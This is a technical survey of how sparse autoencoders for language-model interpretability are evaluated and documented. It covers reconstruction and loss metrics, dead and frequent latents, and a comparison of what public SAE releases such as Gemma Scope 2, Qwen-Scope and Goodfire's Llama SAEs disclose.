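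Korznikov and colleagues ran four types of SAE on the same benchmark with k = 20 and k = 100. All four matched the true directions more closely at 100, although that is about three times the benchmark's usual number of active features. Average similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.44 to 0.50 for JumpReLU. These results fit the finding that a low L0 does more harm than a high one, but give little support to the idea that an SAE needs to match the true L0 closely. However, the measure only compares directions, so a latent that points the right way but fires too often wouldn't lower the score.

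### Dead latents

Width is misleading if many latents are dead. With ReLU, a latent whose score is negative on every token outputs zero and gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so training can't revive it. TopK has a similar problem with latents that are never in the top k. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that gives dead latents a gradient.

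Chaudhry and colleagues found that TopK lost over 95% of its latents on artificial data whose true directions were very similar. They didn't use any extra methods for reviving latents, so this result probably overstates the problem for TopK as people normally train it.

A low L0 makes dead latents more likely because fewer latents fire and learn on each token. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), SAEs with lower k took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also attribute the poor results of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 on SynthSAEBench to dead latents, so either dead latents or feature mixing could explain why a sparse SAE does badly.

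Adding width may not help. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), tripling the width of a standard SAE at the same L0 raised the share of dead latents to 89.4%, so the number of live latents was less than a third of the original width.

Dead-latent figures also depend on how much text the evaluator uses. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. The protein SAE at layer 4 had 51 dead latents when measured over 100 training steps, or about 200,000 tokens, but only 9 over 1,000 steps. If a latent fires independently on each token with a probability of 1 in 5 million, it has a 66% chance of never firing in the 2.1 million tokens that McDougall and colleagues used for L0 and explained variance. Over the 51 million tokens they used to measure firing frequencies, that chance falls to about 1 in 28,000.

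### Very frequent latents

L0 equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. If an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens. But the frequencies can be very uneven. Twenty latents that each fire on half of all tokens would contribute 10 to the L0, leaving 40 for all the other latents. A histogram of firing frequencies, usually on a logarithmic scale, shows this unevenness along with the dead and nearly dead latents.

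Many researchers have considered very frequent latents a training fault. McDougall and colleagues found them slightly less interpretable than rarer ones and added a penalty on them. A latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 across a batch, so the approximate gradient that JumpReLU already uses for L0 also works for this penalty. With an aggressive version of the penalty, no latents fired on more than 10% of tokens.

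Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these frequently active latents often represent something real. Some tracked a token's position in the text or its part of speech, and others helped regulate how spread out the language model's predictions were. Many came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. An SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's value can't be negative. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions that these latents covered from the activations and trained new SAEs, few new frequently active latents appeared. If the latents were only a side effect of training, the new SAEs should have developed them again.

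If a signal is present on 40% of tokens, an SAE with a 10% limit has to split it among at least four latents or leave some of it out of the reconstruction. The absence of frequent latents in Gemma Scope 2 therefore results from the penalty and doesn't show that Gemma 3 has no signals that frequent. The penalty also complicates comparisons of L0, because in an SAE trained without it, latents that are active on almost every token may account for part of the same L0.

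## How much does the language model change when the reconstruction is substituted?

An SAE's errors matter more if they change the language model's predictions. To test this, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure the rise in the model's prediction loss, called the delta loss. Many papers rescale it into a score called loss recovered, which can be close to 1 even when the predictions get substantially worse.

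### The substitution test

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The evaluator runs the language model on held-out text, in this case 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, and records its cross-entropy loss. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

CE = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token | text so far)

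The evaluator then runs the same text again. At the hook point, the software passes each token's activation through the SAE and writes the reconstruction in its place. The later layers work from the reconstruction, and the evaluator records the new loss. A further run replaces the activation with an uninformative vector, usually all zeros, which is known as ablation. The two measures are:

Delta loss = CE_SAE − CE_clean

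Loss recovered = (CE_ablated − CE_SAE) / (CE_ablated − CE_clean)

Loss recovered is 1 if the substitution leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as ablation does. Conventions for the unscaled change in loss (delta loss) vary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) subtracts the loss after substitution from the clean loss, rather than the reverse, so more negative values are worse. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) divides the delta loss by the clean loss.

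Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the substitution changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first candidate comes next, the loss is unchanged, although the model has swapped its second and third choices. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

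KL = Σ_v p_clean(v) ln [p_clean(v) / p_SAE(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.42. It also can't be negative, whereas improvements on some tokens can cancel out damage on others in the average delta loss. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the rescaled version that SAEBench uses:

KL score = 1 − KL_SAE / KL_ablated

An evaluator also has to decide whether to substitute reconstructions for the special markers that begin and end texts. This choice can affect the result even if the average excludes the markers' own losses, because attention can carry the error from a bad reconstruction of the first marker to every later token.

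### How 0.99 and 0.75 can describe the same SAE

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists results for an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It belongs to Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite for the Gemma 2 models. The evaluation used 409,600 tokens:

| At the hook point | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 2.94 | 0 |
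| SAE reconstruction | 3.05 | 0.10 |
| Ablation | 12.44 | 10.06 |

The delta loss is 3.05 − 2.94 = 0.11. Loss recovered is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 9.39 / 9.50, or 0.99. The KL score is also 0.99, but the explained variance is only 0.75, at an L0 of about 80.

A delta loss of 0.11 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token falls by about 10%, from 5.3% to 4.7%. The exact delta loss could differ from 0.11 by 0.01 or more, because 0.11 is a small difference between two rounded numbers.

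Part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.75 comes from the different baselines. Explained variance compares the SAE with always outputting the mean activation, while this loss recovered score compares it with outputting zeros, which is a worse guess. Neuronpedia's figures can be used to roughly correct for this. The mean squared error is 1.54 per entry, or about 3,550 over all 2,304 entries. The average activation has a length of 149, so outputting zeros would give a squared error of about 149², or 22,200. The SAE's error is 16% of that, so explained variance with a zero baseline would be about 0.84.

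That still leaves most of the gap unexplained. If damage grew in proportion to squared error, 16% of the error would cause 16% of the damage, a delta loss of about 1.5. The actual figure is 14 times smaller. The later layers may hardly use many of the directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly, or they may work well despite moderate errors but fail when the whole activation is removed. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

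In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) suggest an explanation of the first kind for a similar result. They applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version's activations. The loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat version, but the variance figures looked less favourable. They speculate that fine-tuning had added chat-specific features that contribute to the variance but have little effect on next-token prediction.

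No general rule converts explained variance into delta loss. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and delta loss for SAEs with the same L0 and different widths. However, TopK SAEs had lower delta loss than other types at the same squared error, and the power law could fail to hold when k changed after training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally improved the models' predictions.

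*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that substituting an SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions significantly more than substituting a random point at the same distance from the original activation. Much of this difference disappeared when the random changes followed the directions in which real activations vary, although the results depended heavily on the layer.

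### How the ablation baseline flatters the score

In the Gemma example, the ablated model predicts about as well as uniform guessing. Its loss is 12.44, and giving each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45.

With such a high baseline, even serious damage looks minor. If the SAE raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.94, the typical probability of the correct token would fall by 63%, but loss recovered would still be 0.89. The score also depends on the choice of baseline. With a delta loss of 0.11 and an ablated loss of 4.94 instead of 12.44, loss recovered would be 0.945. A reader who has only the score can't work out the delta loss or compare the score with one that uses another baseline.

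*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) defines loss recovered with zero ablation. Chaudhry and colleagues instead replace every activation with the average activation in the batch. They argue that zeros are unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and that the resulting disruption makes the missing information seem more important than it is. Mean ablation should usually give a lower loss than zero ablation, which makes it a stricter baseline. It also brings loss recovered closer to explained variance, since an SAE that always outputs the mean would score 0 on both.

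Mean ablation of the residual stream is a weak baseline. If every position has the same vector, the later layers receive no information about the text, though Chaudhry and colleagues describe the mean as lacking only fine-grained detail. Attention can only average identical vectors, so the model makes the same prediction at every position, which at best reflects how common each token is. An SAE can easily beat this baseline and still lose much of the information the model had computed about a passage.

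### Damage as lost training compute

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, based on training compute. Language models trained with more compute reach a lower loss, and developers can fit a curve to this relationship. The evaluator uses the curve to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted, then reports that amount as a share of the original model's training compute.

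"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that substituting the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2%, measured against zero ablation.

The compute scale reflects how much compute it would take to make up a given delta loss, which can vary. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.3, a delta loss of 0.11 is equivalent to keeping 43% of the compute. If the tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.1, the same delta loss is equivalent to keeping 8%.

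The calculation needs a reliable curve for similar models, which people outside the developer often don't have. The 10% figure means only that GPT-4 with the SAE has the same average loss as the model the smaller training run would produce. It doesn't mean that the two have the same abilities, or that the SAE found 10% of GPT-4's features. The proposal hasn't replaced the older measure, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* still used zero ablation in 2026.

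### Differences between hook points

Lieberum and colleagues found consistently higher delta losses for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP or attention SAEs, although all three left a similar share of variance unexplained. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3. This is probably because the residual stream carries the combined output of all the earlier layers, while one MLP or attention layer usually adds only a small part of the total.

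Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100 and one MLP's output has a variance of 4. SAEs that each explain 75% of the variance would introduce squared errors of 25 and 1, respectively. Later layers read from the stream in both cases, so the residual-stream SAE adds a much larger error to their input. The MLP SAE also leaves the rest of the stream intact.

Loss recovered can reverse this ranking because removing one MLP's output also raises the loss less than removing the residual stream does. If removing the MLP's output raised the loss by 0.05 and substituting the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.01, loss recovered would be 0.80. The Gemma residual-stream SAE has a loss recovered of 0.99, even though its delta loss is 11 times as high.

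He and colleagues report a different pattern for Qwen3-1.7B, where attention SAEs preserved the model's performance less well than residual-stream and MLP SAEs. They suggest that attention outputs depend more on interactions with the context, so errors there do more harm. The scale of the measure may also explain the difference. He and colleagues call it "delta LM loss" but describe it as the extent to which the original performance is recovered. If they divided by the increase in loss from ablation, attention SAEs could score worse than the others even while adding less to the loss. Residual-stream and MLP SAEs did well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and gradually better after that.

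### Training on the measure itself

Developers can also train an SAE to preserve the model's predictions directly. McDougall and colleagues did this in a short final stage for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, using this loss:

L = (MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

Here α rescales the KL divergence to the size of the squared error, and β sets its relative weight. The KL term penalizes errors that affect the output, but training on it makes a low delta loss weaker evidence of quality in other respects. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), SAEs trained end to end scored similarly to other SAEs on cross-entropy but did notably worse on several other benchmarks.

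### Damage that the average hides

Delta loss is an average over tokens, so severe damage to an uncommon ability can barely raise it. Suppose a model uses some skill on one token in 1,000, and the substitution cuts the probability of the correct token there from 90% to 0.6%. The loss on those tokens rises by about 5, but this raises the average by only 0.005. The SAE would be useless for studying that skill, even though its delta loss could be excellent.

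Such failures plausibly occur with rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs because ordinary ones represent rare, domain-specific concepts poorly. A larger SAE may not fix the worst cases, since larger SAEs mostly struggle to reconstruct the same contexts as smaller ones, according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

Delta loss varies with the type of text. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on separate parts of the Pile, delta loss was lowest on a collection of formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did badly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English.

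A change of task can make substitution even more damaging. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which takes both images and text. On held-out image captions, loss recovered with zero ablation was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. On three benchmarks of questions about images, accuracy fell only slightly when they substituted reconstructions for the image tokens alone. When they did so for all tokens, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model couldn't give a coherent response. They think this probably happened because the SAEs had learned mainly from captions and simple instructions, while the benchmarks used complex multiple-choice questions.

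## What do published releases disclose?

These figures may be on the model card, in a technical report or in the configuration file. A technical report usually covers a whole suite rather than the particular SAE someone has downloaded, and a configuration file usually records settings without explanation.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of what SAE uploads disclose. Two studies of Hugging Face as a whole suggest that thin documentation is normal there. Of the 1.9 million models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% had a tag for the base model and only 7.1% had one for the training dataset. These figures miss cards that name the dataset only in their text. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scores the completeness of 97,940 automatically generated inventories of what models consist of. Model-card documentation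 averaged 19.5% complete, the lowest of five categories.

SAE uploads may do better or worse than that. The releases compared here illustrate the range of practice, but they aren't a representative sample.

### A full table in 2024

Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 SAEs through an informal forum post. The post has a row of figures for every SAE, including these:

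| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Live latents | Loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |

GPT-2 small's original loss is 3.3, so the delta loss is about 0.02 at layer 0 and 0.27 at layer 11. Bloom rounds the original loss to one decimal place, so each delta loss could be off by 0.05, which is more than the entire value at layer 0.

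The layer 11 SAE explains more variance than the layer 9 SAE and uses fewer latents per token, but it raises the model's loss by about 0.27, compared with about 0.15 for layer 9. Judged only by explained variance and L0, the layer 11 SAE would look better.

Layer 0 has the best reconstruction, but its activations are unusually simple. According to Bloom's public training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, the hook point is the residual stream before the first layer. Each activation there depends only on the token and its position, because no layer has yet added information from other tokens. An explained variance of 99% on such activations doesn't indicate how well an SAE would do later in the model.

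The post also omits the formula for explained variance and the number of tokens behind the table, and its summary gives the first layer's L0 as 5, not 12.24. It does give the training text (300 million tokens from OpenWebText), the learning rate and the sparsity weight. Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 2-res-jb* page lists the width as 24,576, which the post rounds to 25,000, and adds a context length of 128 tokens. The training log also records the random seed and the separate parts of the loss.

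Bloom had also published the training code, and by the next day a reader had found an error in it. The code used ghost gradients, an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the SAE misses. The method takes the exponential of a dead latent's score, which has a nonzero gradient even when the score is negative. Bloom's code applied ReLU first, which set every negative score to zero, so the extra term gave the encoder no gradient for those scores.

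After further tests, Bloom concluded that the later layers had few dead latents because the new SAEs were about half as wide as earlier ones. The percentages in the table still described the released SAEs, but the explanation for them had been wrong. Readers could not have discovered this without the code.

Relying on code and configuration files also causes problems because software changes. Bloom later uploaded the weights again, as *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, so that people could load them without the old code. The card for another Bloom release, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, lists none of the training settings. They are all in the configuration file, which also records the library version. A note on the card warns that its loading instructions are out of date.

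### Which model, which layer, how wide?

The more recent suites are much larger, so users first have to work out which SAE they have downloaded. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. In each repository's card, McDougall and colleagues explain the folders and recommend which SAEs to use.

The card for the 4B chat model still had an error on 24 August 2026. Its heading paragraph correctly identifies the model, but an example further down describes the residual-stream SAEs as trained on the 270M base model. The sample code then requests layer 12 from a folder that covers only four layers, which McDougall and colleagues' technical report lists as 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the 4B model. Layer 12 is on the report's list for the 270M model. Most likely, someone adapted the 270M card and missed two places. A user would probably notice quickly because the two models'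 activations have different lengths, but mistakes like this are why a card shouldn't be the only record of details that the configuration file can specify exactly.

The card lists the width of 262,144 latents as "256k", but Google DeepMind's announcement recommends it as "262k". Folder names in the repository use "262k", so a user who copies "256k" from the card into the loading code won't find the SAE.

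Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in spring 2026, covers seven Qwen models. Qwen's card for the Qwen3-30B-A3B SAEs, as copied on the code-hosting site GitCode in May 2026, gives a width of 131,072, activations of 2,048 numbers and a k of 100, and lists the shape of every matrix. It describes the hook point only as the residual stream, but the sample code shows that this is the output of each layer.

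The model card numbers the layers from 0 to 47, but the technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), numbers them from 1 to 48. Someone who reads about layer 20 in the report and loads the file for layer 20 could therefore get the wrong SAE without seeing an error message.

Goodfire's SAEs for two Llama models, from January 2025, have the shortest descriptions among the larger releases. The card for Llama 3.1 8B gives the layer, 19, but not the width or the kind of hook point. The card for Llama 3.3 70B uses the same template with layer 50. Neuronpedia's *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf* page gives the 70B SAE's hook point, the residual stream after the layer, but shows only "No Configuration Found" under "Configuration". Readers can still recover the width from the shape of the weight matrices, so its absence is mainly an inconvenience.

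Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page, part of the SAELens documentation, lists the exact hook name and width for each Qwen-Scope SAE. The width is 81,920, which the technical report rounds to 80K. The page has no column for L0 or explained variance.

### Exact values, bands and targets for L0

Releases disclose L0 more often than any other figure, but they don't always give the measured value. The first Gemma Scope release put the average L0 in the folder name. For example, the SAE that Lieberum and colleagues used for their public demonstration is in a folder called "average_l0_71".

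Gemma Scope 2 labels its SAEs by L0 range. On the 4B card, "small" means an L0 of 10–20, "medium" 30–60 and "large" 60–150. In Google DeepMind's announcement, "large" starts at 90. The L0 training targets in the technical report are 10, 50 and 150 for the four selected layers, and 10 and 100 for the sets that cover every layer. One "large" SAE could thus have more than twice the L0 of another, which would make a comparison of their explained variance unfair.

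The card refers readers to the configuration file or Neuronpedia for the exact value. It describes the bands as targets, but doesn't specify whether the number in the file is also a target or a measurement. Neuronpedia doesn't always have this information. Its page for one of the suite's transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input), *gemma-3-4b-it · 26-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k*, again shows "No Configuration Found".

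Qwen-Scope's repository names include "L0_50" or "L0_100", but these numbers are k, the most latents that the SAE can use on a token, and the actual number can be lower. In the version of TopK that Deng and colleagues describe, ReLU also removes negative scores, so with k = 100, a token with only 90 positive scores would have 90 active latents. The card's sample code leaves out the ReLU and keeps the 100 highest scores regardless of sign, so it would return ten extra latents with negative values for that token.

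One community release shows a gap between k and L0. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, which the user juiceb0xc0de uploaded to Hugging Face, contains 30 SAEs with a k of 50. Their mean L0 is 46.4.

In the same table, the SAE for layer 5 has an L0 of 50.10, which shouldn't be possible when no token can have more than 50 active latents. The card mentions a warm-up schedule for sparsity, so the average might include early training steps with a looser limit. But the card doesn't explain how its author measured L0, so a reader can't tell whether the other 29 values have the same problem.

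Chanin (2025), in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, also gives a row for every SAE. In one of the sets, explained variance varies from 0.72 to 0.77 between layers 11 and 24, while L0 is listed as exactly 40 for every SAE. That figure is presumably the k from training, which is useful to report but should be labelled k.

### Few reconstruction figures for the largest suites

Goodfire, Qwen and Google DeepMind all leave explained variance off their model cards, and there is little about it in the technical reports either.

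In the Gemma Scope 2 report, McDougall and colleagues measured FVU and delta loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, after masking special tokens. They plot the results but give no table of values. The text refers to curves for the middle of each Gemma model, but the figure covers only the residual-stream SAEs for the 1B model. Someone who downloads an SAE for the 4B chat model therefore won't find reconstruction results for that model in either document.

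The 1B curves also cannot replace the missing ones. Unless the report notes otherwise, its evaluations use the kind of text Google trained the base models on. But the chat SAEs were trained further on conversations, which are what most of their users will want to study.

Qwen-Scope's report is mostly about applications, such as steering and finding redundant benchmark questions. Its training section gives no explained variance or delta loss, and Deng and colleagues call the number of dead latents in almost all the SAEs "negligible" without giving counts. The applications are some evidence that the SAEs are useful. In one, turning off a single latent stopped a model from switching to Chinese in an English answer. But users can't tell from successes with selected latents how much of an activation the reconstruction leaves out, or whether the SAEs for layer 10 are better than those for layer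 30.

Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) mentions evaluations on "typical sparsity and fidelity metrics" but reports only L0, which is 91 for the 8B model and 121 for the 70B model. Goodfire also tested steering by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate responses from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as talking like a pirate. The announcement explains this method in a footnote but omits the scores. Goodfire had already done the measurements, so publishing them would have taken almost no extra work.

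He and colleagues report much more for their Qwen3 suite, charting explained variance and a loss measure for every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models at each of three hook points. The charts show weak spots that an average would hide, such as the notably lower explained variance of the SAEs for MLP outputs in the 4B model's middle layers. For the 8B model, they trained SAEs only for layers 0 to 8 and acknowledge that they haven't fully evaluated them. Unusually, they published the paper first, in June 2026, with the code and weights to follow "in the coming months".

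The same paper has a table comparing five SAE suites by model, training data, hook point, layers, width and activation function. The table has no column for quality, which would have been hard to fill in. Its list of widths is also incomplete, omitting the 128K SAEs from Qwen-Scope and the million-latent SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. Errors like these are easy to make when the information is spread over cards, reports and file names.

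Small uploads sometimes disclose more than the large suites. In about 50 words, the card for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, from July 2026, gives the model, layer, width, k, learning rate, training text, number of tokens, explained variance (about 0.80) and two autointerp scores. Hugging Face still displays a warning that the card's metadata is empty or missing.

At the other extreme is wenxus's *sparse_autoencoder*, a set of four SAEs with a 24-byte README, barely enough for a licence tag. The file names identify the model and hook point, and each SAE has a settings file of about 474 bytes. An upload message links the SAEs to a project on feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a wider one. The SAEs may be good enough for that project, but anyone outside it would have to evaluate them from scratch.

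### Training text and what the makers left out

Goodfire does better at reporting training data. Its cards name LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. He et al. trained on between 5 and 9 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages. HuggingAnalist, in *sae qwen2.5 0.5B res*, lists a 100-million-token mix of mathematical reasoning, safety examples, jailbreak prompts and general web text, but doesn't give the proportions.

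The Gemma Scope 2 report describes the base-model SAEs' training text only as coming from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data, which Google hasn't published. The chat SAEs used prompts from two public datasets, with answers generated by the Gemma models. The report doesn't give the number of training tokens. It mostly covers changes from the first Gemma Scope, whose card lists between 4 and 16 billion tokens depending on width. The Gemma Scope 2 report also doesn't list which SAEs had extra training to preserve the model's predictions, so users don't know which delta losses to treat with more caution.

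The SmolLM2 card lists most settings, down to the type of GPU, but doesn't name the training text. Its total of 3.14 billion tokens is easy to misread because it is the sum over all 30 SAEs. The stopping steps in the table imply that each SAE was trained on between 66 and 164 million tokens.

Deng and colleagues filtered out activations with extremely large norms before training. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. The 30B card doesn't mention the filter, and its sample code runs the SAE on every token, including the first. If the SAE wasn't trained on such activations, the latents it selects for them may be meaningless. L0 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the code always selects 100 latents.

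Goodfire says in its model cards that "toxic features were removed" from its SAEs before release, and invites safety researchers to request them. It doesn't report how many latents it removed, or whether it measured the published L0 before or after removing them. On text that used to activate the missing latents, L0 will now be lower and the reconstruction worse. If someone searches an SAE for a latent about racist abuse, for example, and finds none, they can't conclude that Llama doesn't represent the concept.

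Qwen's card also states that SAEs trained on base models are usually reasonable to use on further-trained versions of those models, but it includes no measurements to support this. This held for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B but failed badly for a newer Gemma model.

### A card that checks earlier figures

The evidence for that failure comes from the most informative community card in the group, *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* (2026) by Andrew Tawfeek (username atawfeek). Tawfeek tested three existing SAEs for the base version of Gemma-4-E4B on activations from the instruction-tuned version and reports explained variances of −1008, −268 and −69 on ordinary text. At layer 7, the squared error was therefore about a thousand times the variance. A further 25 million tokens of training per layer raised the values to between 0.81 and 0.83 on the same text, with L0 close to the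 original 100.

The card includes the formula for explained variance, the context length and which tokens the evaluation excluded. It also describes the test text, which consisted of about 262,000 tokens of general text and the same number of chat tokens, none of which overlapped with the training data. With this information, another researcher could repeat the test and should get nearly the same numbers.

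Tawfeek also found that an earlier check had overstated the original SAEs' explained variance, even on the base model. That check used seven short texts of about 50 tokens and gave values of 0.87–0.89. On the longer test, the values for the three layers were 0.19, 0.75 and 0.79. Almost all of the difference came from 0.1% of the tokens. At layer 7, those tokens accounted for 88% of the total squared error, and without them explained variance was 0.90.

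If the problem tokens occurred at random, a 350-token test would have about a 70% chance of containing none. Filtering by norm wouldn't have found them either, because their activations didn't have especially large norms. A model card that reported only an explained variance of 0.88 would have been accurate for the seven texts but badly misleading about layer 7 on longer passages.

The card also gives context for its dead-latent figures. For layer 21, the tracker used in training counted 3,329 dead latents out of 65,536, or 5%. On about 524,000 test tokens, 15,080 latents, or 23%, never fired. The card attributes the difference to latents that fire very rarely, and the layer's high count partly to a problem during training. When the run reinitialized 7,343 dead latents at too large a scale, explained variance fell from 0.82 to about 0.74, and the layer needed an extra round of training.

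According to the limitations section, Tawfeek did not measure delta loss, compute an autointerp score or test on code, other languages or longer texts, and each SAE came from a single run. The SmolLM2 card has a similar list under the heading "What this is NOT". It includes warnings that nobody has tested whether the latents are interpretable and that training on the last three layers stopped while explained variance was still rising.

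That list is more useful than a generic disclaimer, but it doesn't account for the jump in explained variance from 0.940 at layer 10 to 0.989 at layer 11. The number of training steps falls by half between the same two layers. The SAE may really be better at layer 11, or a few very large activations may appear at that layer and dominate the score. The card doesn't state which tokens the evaluation included, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

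### The releases side by side

In the table, "card" includes Bloom's announcement post, and "report" means a technical report or paper. A dash means the item is missing from both the card and the report's account of training and evaluation. Configuration files may contain other settings.

| Release | Width | L0 | Explained variance | Effect on loss | Dead latents | Training text | Training tokens | Limitations |
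|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, GPT-2 small | card | card, per layer | card, per layer | card, per layer | card, per layer | card | card | card, briefly |
| McDougall and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B chat | card | band on card, exact value in configuration file | report, 1B model only | report, 1B model only | report, as firing-frequency charts | report, partly public | — | report, in general terms |
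| Qwen, Qwen3-30B-A3B | card | card, as k | — | — | report, no count | report, in-house | — | — |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B | — | card | — | — | — | card | — | card, removed latents only |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3 | report | report, as target | report, as charts | report, as charts | — | report | report | report |
| atawfeek, Gemma-4-E4B | card | card, per layer | card, per layer | card, as not measured | card, per layer | card | card | card |
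| juiceb0xc0de, SmolLM2-135M | card | card, per layer | card, per layer | card, as not measured | card, per layer | — | card, as a total | card |
| *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* | card | card, as k | card | — | — | card | card | — |
| wenxus, one-layer model | — | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |

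## Which training records are needed, and does a second run find the same features?

To run an SAE correctly, users need some of the details that these releases omit. Other details matter only for retraining the SAE, for instance to find out how much its latents depend on chance. Researchers who have compared training runs disagree about how many latents reappear.

### Settings for running an SAE

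An SAE only works properly on the kind of activations it was trained on. To reproduce them, a user needs to know the exact version of the language model, the hook point, any scaling of the activations, the context length and how the beginning-of-sequence token was handled. The user also needs k or the thresholds, which determine which latents fire.

An SAE can receive the wrong activations even when the user loads the right language model. SAELens usually loads language models through the TransformerLens library, which has an option, center_writing_weights, that shifts the model's weights so that the entries of every residual-stream vector average zero. This changes the SAE's input, but in a model like GPT-2 it doesn't change the predictions, because each layer subtracts that average before it reads the stream. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* page says it's often best to turn the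 option off. If someone trains an SAE with the option off and a user later runs it with the option on, the language model will behave normally while the SAE gets the wrong vectors.

A model card needs to give the exact name of the hook point, such as "blocks.7.hook_resid_post". The card for *SAE*, an SAE trained on GPT-2, gives only "Layer: 7", which could mean the residual stream before or after the layer, the attention output or the MLP output. All four have 768 dimensions, so running the SAE on the wrong one would not cause an error. A user could test the SAE on each and see which gives the highest explained variance, but one more line in the card would make that unnecessary.

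Missing scaling information can make latents fire when they shouldn't. Suppose the training code divided activations by 10, and a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1. An activation that gives a score of 0.3 in training leaves the latent at zero. If the user doesn't divide by 10, the score is 3 (ignoring the bias), and the latent fires. McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem by building the scaling into the weights after training. They also build in another step that is easy to miss, subtracting the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it.

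Context length matters because an SAE trained on texts of 128 tokens was not trained on any activation from position 129 or later. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*) removed the beginning-of-text marker from their training data, along with any activation more than ten times the reference norm. Users of their SAEs should leave out the same activations.

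The architecture listed in a configuration file can also differ from the one used in training. SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs because they use a fixed threshold after training. JumpReLU is the right setting for running the SAE, but someone who wants to retrain it needs to know that the original method was BatchTopK and what k was.

### Settings for training it again

To repeat a training run, a researcher also needs the dataset, the number of tokens and their order, the batch size, the learning rate, the sparsity schedule, the random seed and the version of the code.

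These settings depend on each other. McDougall and colleagues raised the sparsity weight from zero to its full value over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step. Someone who copied this schedule but trained on only 300 million tokens would spend about two thirds of the run below the full sparsity weight.

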